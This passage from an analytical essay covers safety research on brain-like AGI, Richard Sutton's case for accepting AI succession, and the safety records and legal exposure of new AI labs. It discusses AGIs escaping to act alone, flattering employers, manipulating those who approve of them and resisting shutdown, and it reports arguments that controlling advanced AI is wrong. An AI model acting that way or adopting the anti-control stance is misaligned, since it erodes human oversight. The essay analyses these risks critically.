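Byrnes then examines his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, even if the other person wouldn't mind the lie. Yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them. He concludes that he is honest mainly out of pride, and that this kind of pride could survive a great imbalance of power under the right conditions. One man's introspection and one statesman's career are weak evidence for this, especially since neither man could rewrite other people's minds.

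The AGI might also care about the wrong things. Human sympathy responds to faces, voices and ways of moving, and some people extend it to flies while others don't. An AGI could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its sympathies could also change over time, since people often stop empathising with someone when it feels better not to.

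### An AGI that wants to find the truth

Byrnes's current favourite plan depends on getting an AGI to take pride in honesty. He uses wine as an example to explain why a person takes pride in one thing and not another. Someone might become a proud wine expert because people they admire are wine experts. Or they might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being like them.

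Byrnes expects that an AGI seeking the approval of people who value honesty would first learn to seem honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across. He would instead give it an innate dislike of confusion and hope that this grew into pride in discovering and sharing the truth. He explains his own honesty this way, and admits that he may like the plan because the AGI would resemble him.

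This AGI could read every book and website but not change them. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and discuss the options with people. Byrnes thinks people would basically have to solve the alignment problem before building it, and that it could then help with narrower questions, such as how future technologies might affect an AGI's motives. He expects the right advice to include some drastic, unpopular action that people may refuse to take. If the AGI cared too much about the future, it might escape and act alone, and if it cared too little, it would do the job badly.

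He calls this his favourite plan but writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Seven months earlier, he had said that both of his general approaches had severe problems that might have no solution. The July post is more detailed but still contains no reward function that a programmer could use.

One reader suggested making AIs risk-averse, an idea proposed by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a risky attempt to take over. Byrnes replied that it would also have a reason to flatter its employers. For example, it might earn $500 today by recommending a plan that sounds good but will fail to stop a dangerous superintelligence. Honest advice might prevent the disaster, but people might reject it and pay nothing. An AI that gave up a chance at takeover for a certain $500 could give up a chance of preventing the disaster for the same payment.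 The reader answered that a risk-averse AI would prefer a nearly certain way to remove most of the risk of catastrophe over a less certain way to remove all of it. The two did not reach agreement.

### How the research could affect real systems

Byrnes hopes that when trial and error stops working, developers of brain-like AGI will search the published research for a better reward function and find one that is clearly explained.

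Developers would have to notice the problem in time and take it seriously. Byrnes says that most of the groups he considers to be working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the risk of extinction or think it has an easy solution. He also doubts that companies will ever face immediate commercial pressure to do the most important alignment research. But his plan does sound reasonable to people who don't share his fears. Even some people who want to speed up AI like the idea of an AGI with human-like social instincts.

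### Who does the work and who pays for it

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that one to five full-time-equivalent researchers work on the safety of brain-like AGI. It names only Byrnes as pursuing this agenda, but lists related work by Seth Herd, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead. About four more people, with funding from Google DeepMind and others, study how human learning produces traits such as trust and honesty, hoping that AI could learn them too. More than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting the behaviour of current models. These numbers are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, but the difference is far too large to be a counting error.

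Astera, which funds Byrnes, also funds the kind of capability research that he wishes would stop. In February 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced over $1 billion for brain-inspired AGI research over the coming decade. George, who came from Google DeepMind, now leads the work. McCaleb describes the goal as "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", and Astera's *Neuro-AI* calls exploring alternatives to current models "a strategic imperative".

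Before George joined Astera, Byrnes wrote an essay addressed to him, asking that safety research come first. Byrnes now says that Astera has a few safety-focused staff, but that his colleagues building brain-like AGI don't all share his view of extinction risk. Working for the same organisation may help Byrnes persuade people who could one day need his reward function. But if Astera's programme succeeds before his research does, Astera will have helped create the emergency he is preparing for.

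### How many researchers the scenario deserves

Byrnes says the brain-like scenario is under-resourced "by far" compared with the language-model one. A simple calculation shows what a fairer division might look like. Suppose there are N safety researchers, n of whom prepare for brain-like AGI, which has probability p. The rest prepare for AGI from language models, which has probability 1 − p. If the stakes are equal and every doubling of effort brings the same benefit, the best division maximises

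p · log n + (1 − p) · log(N − n).

At the maximum, moving one researcher in either direction makes no difference, so p/n = (1 − p)/(N − n), which gives n = pN. With 1,000 researchers and p = 0.2, 200 should work on brain-like AGI.

If only five did, the next researcher would add about 50 times as much value there as on language models, since (0.2/5)/(0.8/995) ≈ 50. But the calculation should also count research on reinforcement learning that would apply to brain-like AGI. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 70 people work on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents in general. If all 70 counted fully as working on brain-like AGI safety, the next researcher would add only about three times as much value there as on language models.

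If each doubling of effort on preparing for brain-like AGI reduces the risk by half as much, the first term gets half the weight, and the share falls from 0.2 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. But if the people doing this work are only half as fast, the best number is still 200, because log(n/2) differs from log n only by a constant.

A more distant scenario also leaves time for future researchers to contribute. If they will do as much useful work as M of today's researchers, the first term becomes p · log(M + n), and the best n is pN − (1 − p)M.

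| Assumption, with p = 0.2 | Best number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The two scenarios are otherwise equal | 200 |
| Each doubling of effort helps half as much | 111 |
| Future researchers will do the work of 100 of today's | 120 |
| Both of the above difficulties | 22 |
| Future researchers will do the work of 250 of today's | 0 |

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to arrive suddenly, which is a reason to make M small. If nobody takes the problem seriously until a couple of years before superintelligence, future researchers will have little time to contribute. But someone who expects long, gradual development could accept the same p and reasonably leave most of the work for later.

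The formula also makes the first few researchers look extremely valuable, because it treats going from one researcher to two as equal to going from 100 to 200. That may be wrong in a field where nobody yet knows which approach could work. The case for adding a few more people is much stronger than the case for moving 200 at once.

### Objections to doing the work now

Byrnes says he finds alignment harder than neuroscience because there are few experiments to learn from and no guarantee that a solution exists. Nobody can check whether approval reward would make a brain-like AGI honest until one exists. Researchers can still study the instincts in people, and Byrnes hopes to do this next by using personality research to learn how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different adult motives. Researchers could also give simple agents sympathy and approval rewards and see whether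 the agents learn to manipulate whoever approves of them. A failure would be informative, but success in a weak agent would be little evidence that the rewards would work in an agent that could control the people around it.

Safety research on brain-like AI could also help someone build the dangerous algorithm. Byrnes tries to limit this risk by studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks supply motives, and leaving the details of the cortex alone. But motives are hard to separate entirely from learning. Curiosity rewards help agents learn, and a dislike of confusion, which his favourite plan needs, might do the same. A convincing safety plan could also encourage more people to enter the race. Byrnes asks readers who accept his argument not to start their own brain-like AGI projects in the belief that they will be more careful, since several existing AI companies began that way.

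Language models might reach AGI first and either solve the problem or make it irrelevant. Byrnes answers that nobody yet knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different possibilities. This is a good reason for someone to do the work, but p in the calculation should be the chance that brain-like AGI arrives before some other AI has changed the situation so much that today's preparations no longer help. Someone could be nearly certain that people will eventually understand the cortex and still think this chance is low.

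## Sutton's case for accepting succession by AI

Byrnes is looking for a way to stop powerful AI from taking control of the future away from people, but Richard Sutton thinks that control will pass to AI, or to people enhanced by it, whatever anyone does. He made the case in *AI Succession*, a 2023 talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. "We should embrace it and prepare for it," he said, in a passage that *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes and condemns. According to Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, Sutton did not claim in the talk that machines would kill us. He thought a carefully managed transition could give humanity a "comfortable retirement".

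In September 2025 he gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

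Power will therefore pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans".

### Whether succession is inevitable

The first step is true, but countries have held back some technologies without a world government. Scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, yet many countries ban human cloning, and there is no credible report of a cloned baby. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them. Other agreements have failed. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them.

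AI is harder to restrain than cloning because companies can make money from each improvement. The lack of a world authority would matter most if Byrnes were right that superintelligence needs only a gaming GPU.

Sutton could also argue that an agreement only has to fail once. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the annual risk were 0.2 per cent, the chance would be about 82 per cent. He is probably right that no ban would last forever, but a delay of several decades would matter to everyone alive now and give researchers more time to influence the outcome.

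The human brain is evidence for the second step, but not for when it will happen. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton once put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. The third step is plausible if the first two are right, because nothing suggests that progress has to stop at human level.

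The fourth step is the most doubtful. People dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent people are not the most powerful. Power among people also depends on elections, inheritance, organisation and luck. A superintelligence might differ from us more than we differ from each other, so the comparison with animals could be the better one. But developers design AI, as no animal designed us, and they can influence its goals, what it can access and who can turn it off. If they do this well, its intelligence will add to its owners' power instead of its own. The fourth step therefore assumes that people will either lose control of AI, which safety researchers are trying to prevent, or give it up.

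The conclusion also covers very different futures. Succession would include both a world run by our grandchildren, using implants that improve their memory, and a world run by machines after every person had died. In a 2023 statement that Turing Post quotes, Sutton said he expected enhanced humans to succeed us first and AIs to follow.

### Why Sutton welcomes it

All four steps are predictions, so they cannot show that succession would be good. Everyone alive today will die, but that is no reason for doctors to stop treating patients. Sutton partly accepts this point. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he was asking how we should feel about it. He had been less cautious in a talk at the National University of Singapore on 6 June 2025, where he expected the result to be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News.

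Sutton welcomes succession partly because he thinks AI continues something people have always done. He told the University of Alberta that AI is "totally human", because it comes from our desire to understand the world and make tools to improve ourselves. In his view, we could therefore regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of what they achieve. He told Patel that we could also regard them as alien and be horrified, and that the choice is ours.

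But if this is a choice, we can't infer from it how AIs will behave. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He added that people who think the present is bad are more open to change, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Sutton's dissatisfaction is a reason to look for improvements, but not to accept an unspecified change that people may be unable to reverse.

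Sutton also places AI in the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and some planets can give rise to life. Living things replicate, so parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Now people are beginning to design intelligent things, which could in turn design others. Sutton counts the arrival of designed intelligence as one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks people should be proud of it.

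But a later stage isn't necessarily better. Physicists expect the stars to burn out eventually, and few people would call that progress. Sutton's contrast between replication and design also exaggerates how much designers will understand. They might know the learning algorithm exactly and still be unable to explain what an agent has learned after years of experience.

### Fear, control and cooperation

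Sutton thinks trying to prevent succession would itself do harm. At a conference in Edmonton in 2025, he listed calls to pause AI, limit its computing power and align it with people's goals as examples of "centralized control". He compared them with tariffs, economic sanctions and calls to control speech, and said fear drives the arguments for controlling both AI and people. That September, he told another Shanghai audience that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

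In Singapore he warned that central authorities could abuse their power and become authoritarian. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, publishes its research freely so that no country can control it.

Sutton's worry about concentrated power is reasonable, since a government that controlled a superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. But aligning AI, unlike enforcing a worldwide ban on research, does not require a central authority. Thousands of developers could each design better reward functions and build agents that do what their own users want.

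In Singapore, NUS News reports, Sutton proposed instead to leave the AI as it is and improve its surroundings. He wants AI to find cooperation natural, and he thinks people who grow up where cooperation is irrational will not cooperate.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI gains b each year by cooperating with people and values each year's gain at γ times the previous year's. Cooperation pays better than seizing resources worth G if

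b/(1 − γ) > G.

With b = 10 and γ = 0.95, cooperation is worth 200, so the AI has no reason to seize resources worth 150. If it then learns to provide for itself half of what it used to get from people, b falls to 5 and cooperation is worth only 100. Sutton's fourth step makes this more likely, because an AI that keeps gaining resources and power will need people less.

Sutton could answer that each AI will exist alongside other AIs. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he expected many minds built to a single design and rejected the idea that humans would become irrelevant. AIs might enforce rules against theft and violence among themselves, and these rules could protect people as well. But people enforce such rules among themselves and do not extend most of them to animals.

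Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, offered a different reassurance alongside Sutton at a Toronto conference in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people have driven the dodo and many other species to extinction, often without intending to, so a retirement that depended on the indifference of more powerful beings would not be very secure.

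### Raising agents instead of aligning them

In Toronto, Sutton questioned the aim of alignment. He said it was arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones and asked who should define them. He argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong and that some should be more like citizens than tools. He didn't want to give this freedom to every system and named self-driving vehicles as an exception.

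If Sutton is right, guardrails and off switches are the wrong aim for the most advanced agents. Researchers would instead study how to raise agents well, and what laws and agreements would let them live alongside people. Some existing work would still be useful, such as interpretability, which could help people decide which agents to trust. But if agents are treated as citizens, reading their thoughts would need a good justification.

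Philosophers have given careful support to one part of this view, that controlling AI systems can be wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers Emma, a digital emulation of a human brain, and argues that some ways of controlling her would be seriously wrong if she had interests like ours. The paper suggests that one could reasonably give at least a 50 per cent chance to her being conscious and having moral interests. On current evidence, one could not reasonably give less than a 1 per cent chance to her interests being comparable to an ordinary human's. Even at 1 per cent, a company that mistreated a million such emulations would, on average, wrong 10,000 beings with interests comparable to ours.

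This argument is much stronger for a copy of a human brain than for an agent that learned from random weights. Declining to give AIs power is also different from mistreating them. People could refuse to make an AI suffer, or to build one that might, without letting it decide humanity's future.

Patel suggested a compromise based on parenting. He said parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career, but they can teach honesty and other good values in case the child becomes powerful. He thought people could similarly give AIs "robust and steerable and prosocial values". Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he said this doesn't stop us from giving children a good education, and that an AI could still learn to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

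Sutton acknowledged that we try to teach children general principles, and added one of his own, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. He also expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents. He was more critical of attempts to settle the long-term future, which he called "kind of aggressive" because people who want different futures will come into conflict. He would rather people worked on more local goals, such as those for their own lives and families.

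Parents begin with a child who already has human drives, but the designers of a reinforcement-learning agent have to choose its first reward function. Even if the agent is later allowed to set its own goals, that original reward will influence which ones it adopts. Sutton and Silver's proposal to let users correct an agent's rewards is closer to ordinary alignment than Sutton's talk of free citizens suggests.

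The values an AI is raised with might not last, either. Sutton imagines AIs that send out copies of themselves to learn new subjects and then merge what the copies learned into one mind. He warned Patel that the imported information could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and change the mind that absorbed it. If so, even agents with good values would need protection against corruption, and people would need a way to detect changes in those values.

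### Whether successors would matter morally

Sutton's definition of intelligence doesn't mention consciousness, and his four steps apply equally to machines that feel nothing. Many people would regard a universe containing only such machines as empty, whatever they achieved. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, finds that some people fear AI will cost humanity its agency and survival, while others hope it could protect humanity from other dangers or carry its legacy beyond Earth. However, nobody would be left to appreciate that legacy if the machines carrying it felt nothing.

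Even if conscious successors kept the universe from being empty, that would not necessarily justify replacing us. *Eigenism* (2026) imagines replacing human civilisation with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If eight billion people each have a welfare of 100, their total is 800 billion. If each AI has a welfare of only 0.01, the AIs' total is 1 trillion, so a theory that adds up welfare favours the replacement. *Eigenism* rejects this conclusion because it values minds that are unique and connected to one another. It would restrict AIs' autonomy until society had integrated them, so they could still become something like Sutton's citizens later. Sutton himself appeals to AI's place in the universe rather than to total welfare.

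### Who has agreed to it

Sutton wants change to be voluntary, but he also thinks succession is inevitable, and people cannot meaningfully consent to something they have no power to refuse. Some people might choose to enhance themselves or treat an AI as their heir, but their choices would affect everyone else if the AIs they created took control of shared resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejects the idea that the planet would be better off with AI and no people. He offered to put the question to a vote in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*

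Sutton usually answers that people have less control than they imagine. His 2024 interview on *The Trajectory*, a podcast by the market researcher Daniel Faggella, is titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". No one person directs history, but people's lack of influence over nuclear weapons is usually a reason to want more influence, and it wouldn't justify giving them less over AI.

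Faggella also organised a symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected there that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that such ideas have gained momentum, and notes that some supporters explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction. Sutton is one of these supporters, since he hopes for peaceful coexistence.

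### Schmidhuber and Silver

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent an influential neural network called the LSTM, expects AIs that set their own goals to spread into space, where most resources are. Like Sutton, he sees this as a step in the development of the universe, but he relies less on cooperation. In a 2017 interview with the Guardian, he predicted that AIs would pay about as much attention to us as we do to ants. People seldom harm ants deliberately, but they may destroy nests when they build a road.

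David Silver was Sutton's student and wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with him, but does not seem to have endorsed succession publicly. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Fortune (2026). Wired's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) reports that the company wants to build "superlearners" that go beyond human intelligence in many domains. Silver told one of his investors that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity", according to Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*. That makes human benefit the aim but leaves open who should ultimately hold power.

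Silver also told Wired that training agents in simulations would help with safety, because developers could see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Such a test would also be useful to Sutton, whose hopes depend on powerful agents cooperating with weaker ones. But Sutton thinks any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, so by his reasoning an agent that treated weaker ones well in a simulation might behave differently outside it.

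## What companies pursuing other routes say and do about safety

If a new kind of AI replaces language models, its first safety measures will be those its developer has prepared. Several young companies now have enough money to try building one. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's report that 29 research start-ups known as neolabs, all founded within two years, raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product and slightly more than half had published code, so outsiders have little to examine except the companies' own statements.

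Some neolabs still work with language models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and offers a platform for fine-tuning AI models.

Large investments are weak evidence that the alternatives will work, because investors can back a route to AGI that they expect to fail. For example, if an investor thinks a company will be worth either $1 trillion or nothing, a 0.5 per cent chance of success is enough to justify a $5 billion valuation, before accounting for delays and later share issues.

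### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's aim at Ineffable Intelligence is to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Huang and Lin describe the company's method as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They work for Sequoia, one of its main investors, so this is a sales pitch rather than a technical report. If their description is accurate, Ineffable is moving much further from language models than AlphaProof did, since AlphaProof started from one.

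Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) calls the round Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's investment programme, announced that it would invest in Ineffable alongside the British Business Bank. The programme also gives the start-ups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. Two ministers praised the investment in the announcement, which mentions no safety conditions, though the contract may contain some.

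In September, Kahn reported that six new cofounders were responsible for reinforcement learning, the science team, research engineering, computing infrastructure, fundraising and operations, and "mission acceleration". None of them was in charge of safety. A Fast AI Jobs listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, showed three openings in November, for research, a computing platform and simulated worlds. The company had 11 to 50 employees, so a researcher might work on safety without having it in their job title.

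Two of the cofounders have experience that matters for safety. Wojciech Czarnecki studied agents that learn to cooperate or compete, including teams that played capture the flag in a video game. His group could run Silver's proposed test of watching how agents in a simulation treat one another. Junhyuk Oh led the work on discovering learning rules automatically. Kahn takes his appointment as a sign that Ineffable will use AI to speed up its own research, which would leave less time for Silver's test.

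Larger AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Ineffable does not appear to have published one. It could not just copy an existing framework, because many current tests ask a model questions in ordinary language, such as how to make a weapon. An agent trained without human data might not understand the question even if it could do something dangerous. Ineffable would need to test behaviour, such as whether an agent in a simulation interferes with attempts to switch it off. It would also have to decide in advance which results would make it stop training.

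### AMI Labs

AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, promises AI systems that "are controllable and safe". It replaces text prediction with world models, but these still learn from recordings, many of them made by people. In March 2026, news outlets reported the company's funding as $1.03 billion.

AMI wants to work where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", and it mentions industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. Much of the safety work on such products is ordinary engineering, such as making sure a controller still works when a sensor fails. AMI could do this work very well without learning whether a much more general planner would deceive its users.

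AMI also plans to work with other researchers through open publications and open-source software. Outsiders could then look for plans that its guardrails wrongly allow. LeCun may be right that users can't talk a planner out of its guardrails, but anyone who downloads the planner's code and can edit it can delete them. Without its guardrail, the robot in the earlier coffee example would go straight through the crowd.

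AMI's homepage lists seven people, including LeCun, without job titles. It doesn't identify anyone as responsible for safety, and it mentions no safety framework or outside evaluation.

### Safe Superintelligence and two smaller companies

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. According to Singh, it raised $1 billion within four months, later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion, and has raised $8 billion in total, including $5 billion from Nvidia.

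SSI may still be building on language models. The Decoder reports that Sutskever founded it to explore approaches beyond them, but the company has not described its method. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that current models generalise much worse than people do. A new training method might solve this problem in language models.

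SSI plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". To check this promise, outsiders would need to know how the company measures capabilities and safety. SSI also says its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure, since it has no product cycles. But that business model wouldn't protect it from the pressure to build superintelligence before its rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that such competition could make it harder for developers to put safety first.

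Two smaller companies are more clearly pursuing other routes. Ndea, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, combines neural networks with program synthesis. Its software searches for a program that reproduces a few examples, then runs it on new cases. A short program may be easier to inspect than a network's weights, but the network that guides the search would still be hard to understand. Keen Technologies, founded by the game programmer John Carmack, trains reinforcement-learning agents on Atari games, and Sutton has worked with the company since 2023. Keen announced $20 million in funding in 2022, less than a fiftieth of what Ineffable raised in its first round.

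### What the three best-funded companies have made public

In the table, "none found" is the result of a search in December 2026. A company may have internal rules or unpublished research.

| | Ineffable Intelligence | AMI Labs | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A "superlearner" trained by reinforcement | World models and planners | "A safe superintelligence" |
| Departure from language models | Complete, by its investors' account | Large | Unclear |
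| Position on danger | Silver accepts that there are risks and hopes to study agents in simulations | Guardrails will keep plans safe | Safety is the company's purpose |
| Safety framework | None found | None on its homepage | None found |
| Named safety staff | None found | None on its homepage | None found |
| Safety papers | None found since it was founded | None found | None found |
| Outside evaluation or signed commitments | None found | None on its homepage | None found |
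| Reported funding | $1.1 billion | $1.03 billion | $8 billion |

AMI's position is the easiest of the three to test, because it is about a particular design. Once the company has a planner with guardrails, independent testers can try to make it choose harmful plans. Other organisations have also chosen a design for safety reasons. Singh mentions Conjecture, a start-up that has investigated systems with deliberately limited abilities and reasoning that people can follow.

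Silver's approach requires building agents before studying how they behave. This is reasonable as long as the agents are weak and improve slowly. If progress is as sudden as Byrnes expects, Ineffable might have only a few months when its agents are capable enough to learn from but still safe to study.

SSI's commitment is the broadest, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping it. They could judge more easily if SSI published even one condition under which it would slow down.

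### The charge of safety branding

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains about the safety-sounding terms used by almost everyone he can think of who is trying to surpass language models. He objects to "controllability" and "robustness", and to some uses of "adaptability" and "interpretability".

Byrnes worries about what happens when these researchers meet campaigners who want to pause AI. The campaigners mostly criticise language models. The researchers criticise them too, so they can present themselves as allies while working on something he considers much more dangerous. He believes most of them sincerely hold mistaken views, and expects them to convince their colleagues and government regulators of those views.

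Byrnes wrote this before LeCun founded AMI Labs, so he was not accusing the company. But AMI now uses "controllability" in the way he describes, alongside a plan to surpass language models. The same search found no reply from AMI. Based on LeCun's earlier arguments, AMI might reply that the word describes a real feature of the design, because the planner scores every plan it considers against the guardrails.

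The word is also ambiguous. In control engineering it has an exact meaning. Suppose the state of a machine, x, changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ,

where u is the controller's input and the matrices A and B describe how the machine responds. The machine is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Two unconnected water tanks, for example, are controllable if the controller can fill and drain both, but not if it can reach only one.

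Controllability in this sense is a controller's power over a machine, but people who ask whether an AI is controllable usually want to know whether they could stop or correct it. A planner might be able to put a factory into any state its operators wanted and still resist being switched off. AMI's homepage doesn't define the term. The company could answer much of Byrnes's criticism by saying which meaning it intends and publishing tests of that kind of controllability.

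### Which AI laws would apply

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, which is the first stage of training a language model, but doesn't require it. A general agent trained by reinforcement learning could therefore qualify.

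In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An agent that only controls a robot would not meet this test however capable it was, although the guidelines allow exceptions. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test it and reduce serious risks. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities.

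The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. This exception matters for companies that plan to spend years on research without selling anything. Rules that begin when a model is sold would come too late to prevent harm from a superintelligence that is dangerous in the laboratory.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

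Ineffable could plausibly reach the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it would supply the company's infrastructure, and Adshead (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. If Ineffable used 10,000 of them and each did 5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it would reach the threshold in 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

Ineffable is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue at this stage, though, and money from investors doesn't count, so California probably wouldn't require it to publish a safety framework. If Meta trained the same agent, its advertising revenue would bring it under the stricter rules. The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts a research company without a product that has more than a billion dollars to spend.

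Ineffable might also argue that its agent isn't a foundation model. California's definition requires training on "a broad data set", and it isn't clear whether this includes experience an agent generates for itself. AMI would find that harder to argue about a world model trained on a large collection of video.

### A powerful agent below every threshold

Imagine a company with 20 employees, $30 million from investors and no revenue. It discovers a learning algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes attributes to the brain and trains an agent to the level of a competent engineer. By the upper bound he used for the brain, 20 years of experience takes about 6 × 10²² operations. With 100 data-centre chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training takes

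6 × 10²² ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 17 days. At $3 an hour per chip, it costs roughly $125,000.

| Legal test | Threshold | The company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for general-purpose models | 10²³ operations | 60% of the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | 0.6% |
| Frontier model in California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | 0.06% |
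| Large developer in California and New York | $500 million in revenue | 0% |

Neither American law would apply to the company, nor would any rule in Illinois or elsewhere that relied on these two tests. The EU could still regulate the company if it sold the agent in Europe. Regulators could decide that the agent met the Act's broader definition despite the low figure, and the Commission could then designate it as a systemic risk. But regulators would first have to learn that the agent existed and what it could do.

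Continual learning makes the calculation less clear. If the agent kept learning on the same 100 chips day and night, its total would pass 10²³ operations after another 12 days, 10²⁵ after about eight years and 10²⁶ after 79 years. California counts later reinforcement learning and other major changes towards a model's total, so a system that never stops training could become a frontier model long after its release. If a thousand copies each learned at this rate and then merged what they had learned, their combined total could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month, but it isn't obvious under the law whether their operations should be added together.

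The example depends on an algorithm that nobody has discovered, and on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the agent needed a thousand times as much computation, its training would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above both EU thresholds but below the American one. Legislators could lower the American threshold to 6 × 10²², but it would then also apply to many ordinary models that pose little danger.

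Some rules don't depend on computing power. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems apply to AI in certain medical devices and safety equipment, so they could cover some of AMI's planned products. They would do little about an agent that a company uses only in its own laboratory. A threshold based on research spending instead of revenue would cover well-funded companies such as Ineffable, AMI and SSI before they had anything to sell, but it would leave out the hypothetical company with $30 million.

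Britain has no law on frontier AI comparable to California's, but its government is supplying Ineffable with money and access to supercomputers through Sovereign AI. The government could make further support depend on outside testing and on Ineffable publishing which results would make it stop a training run.
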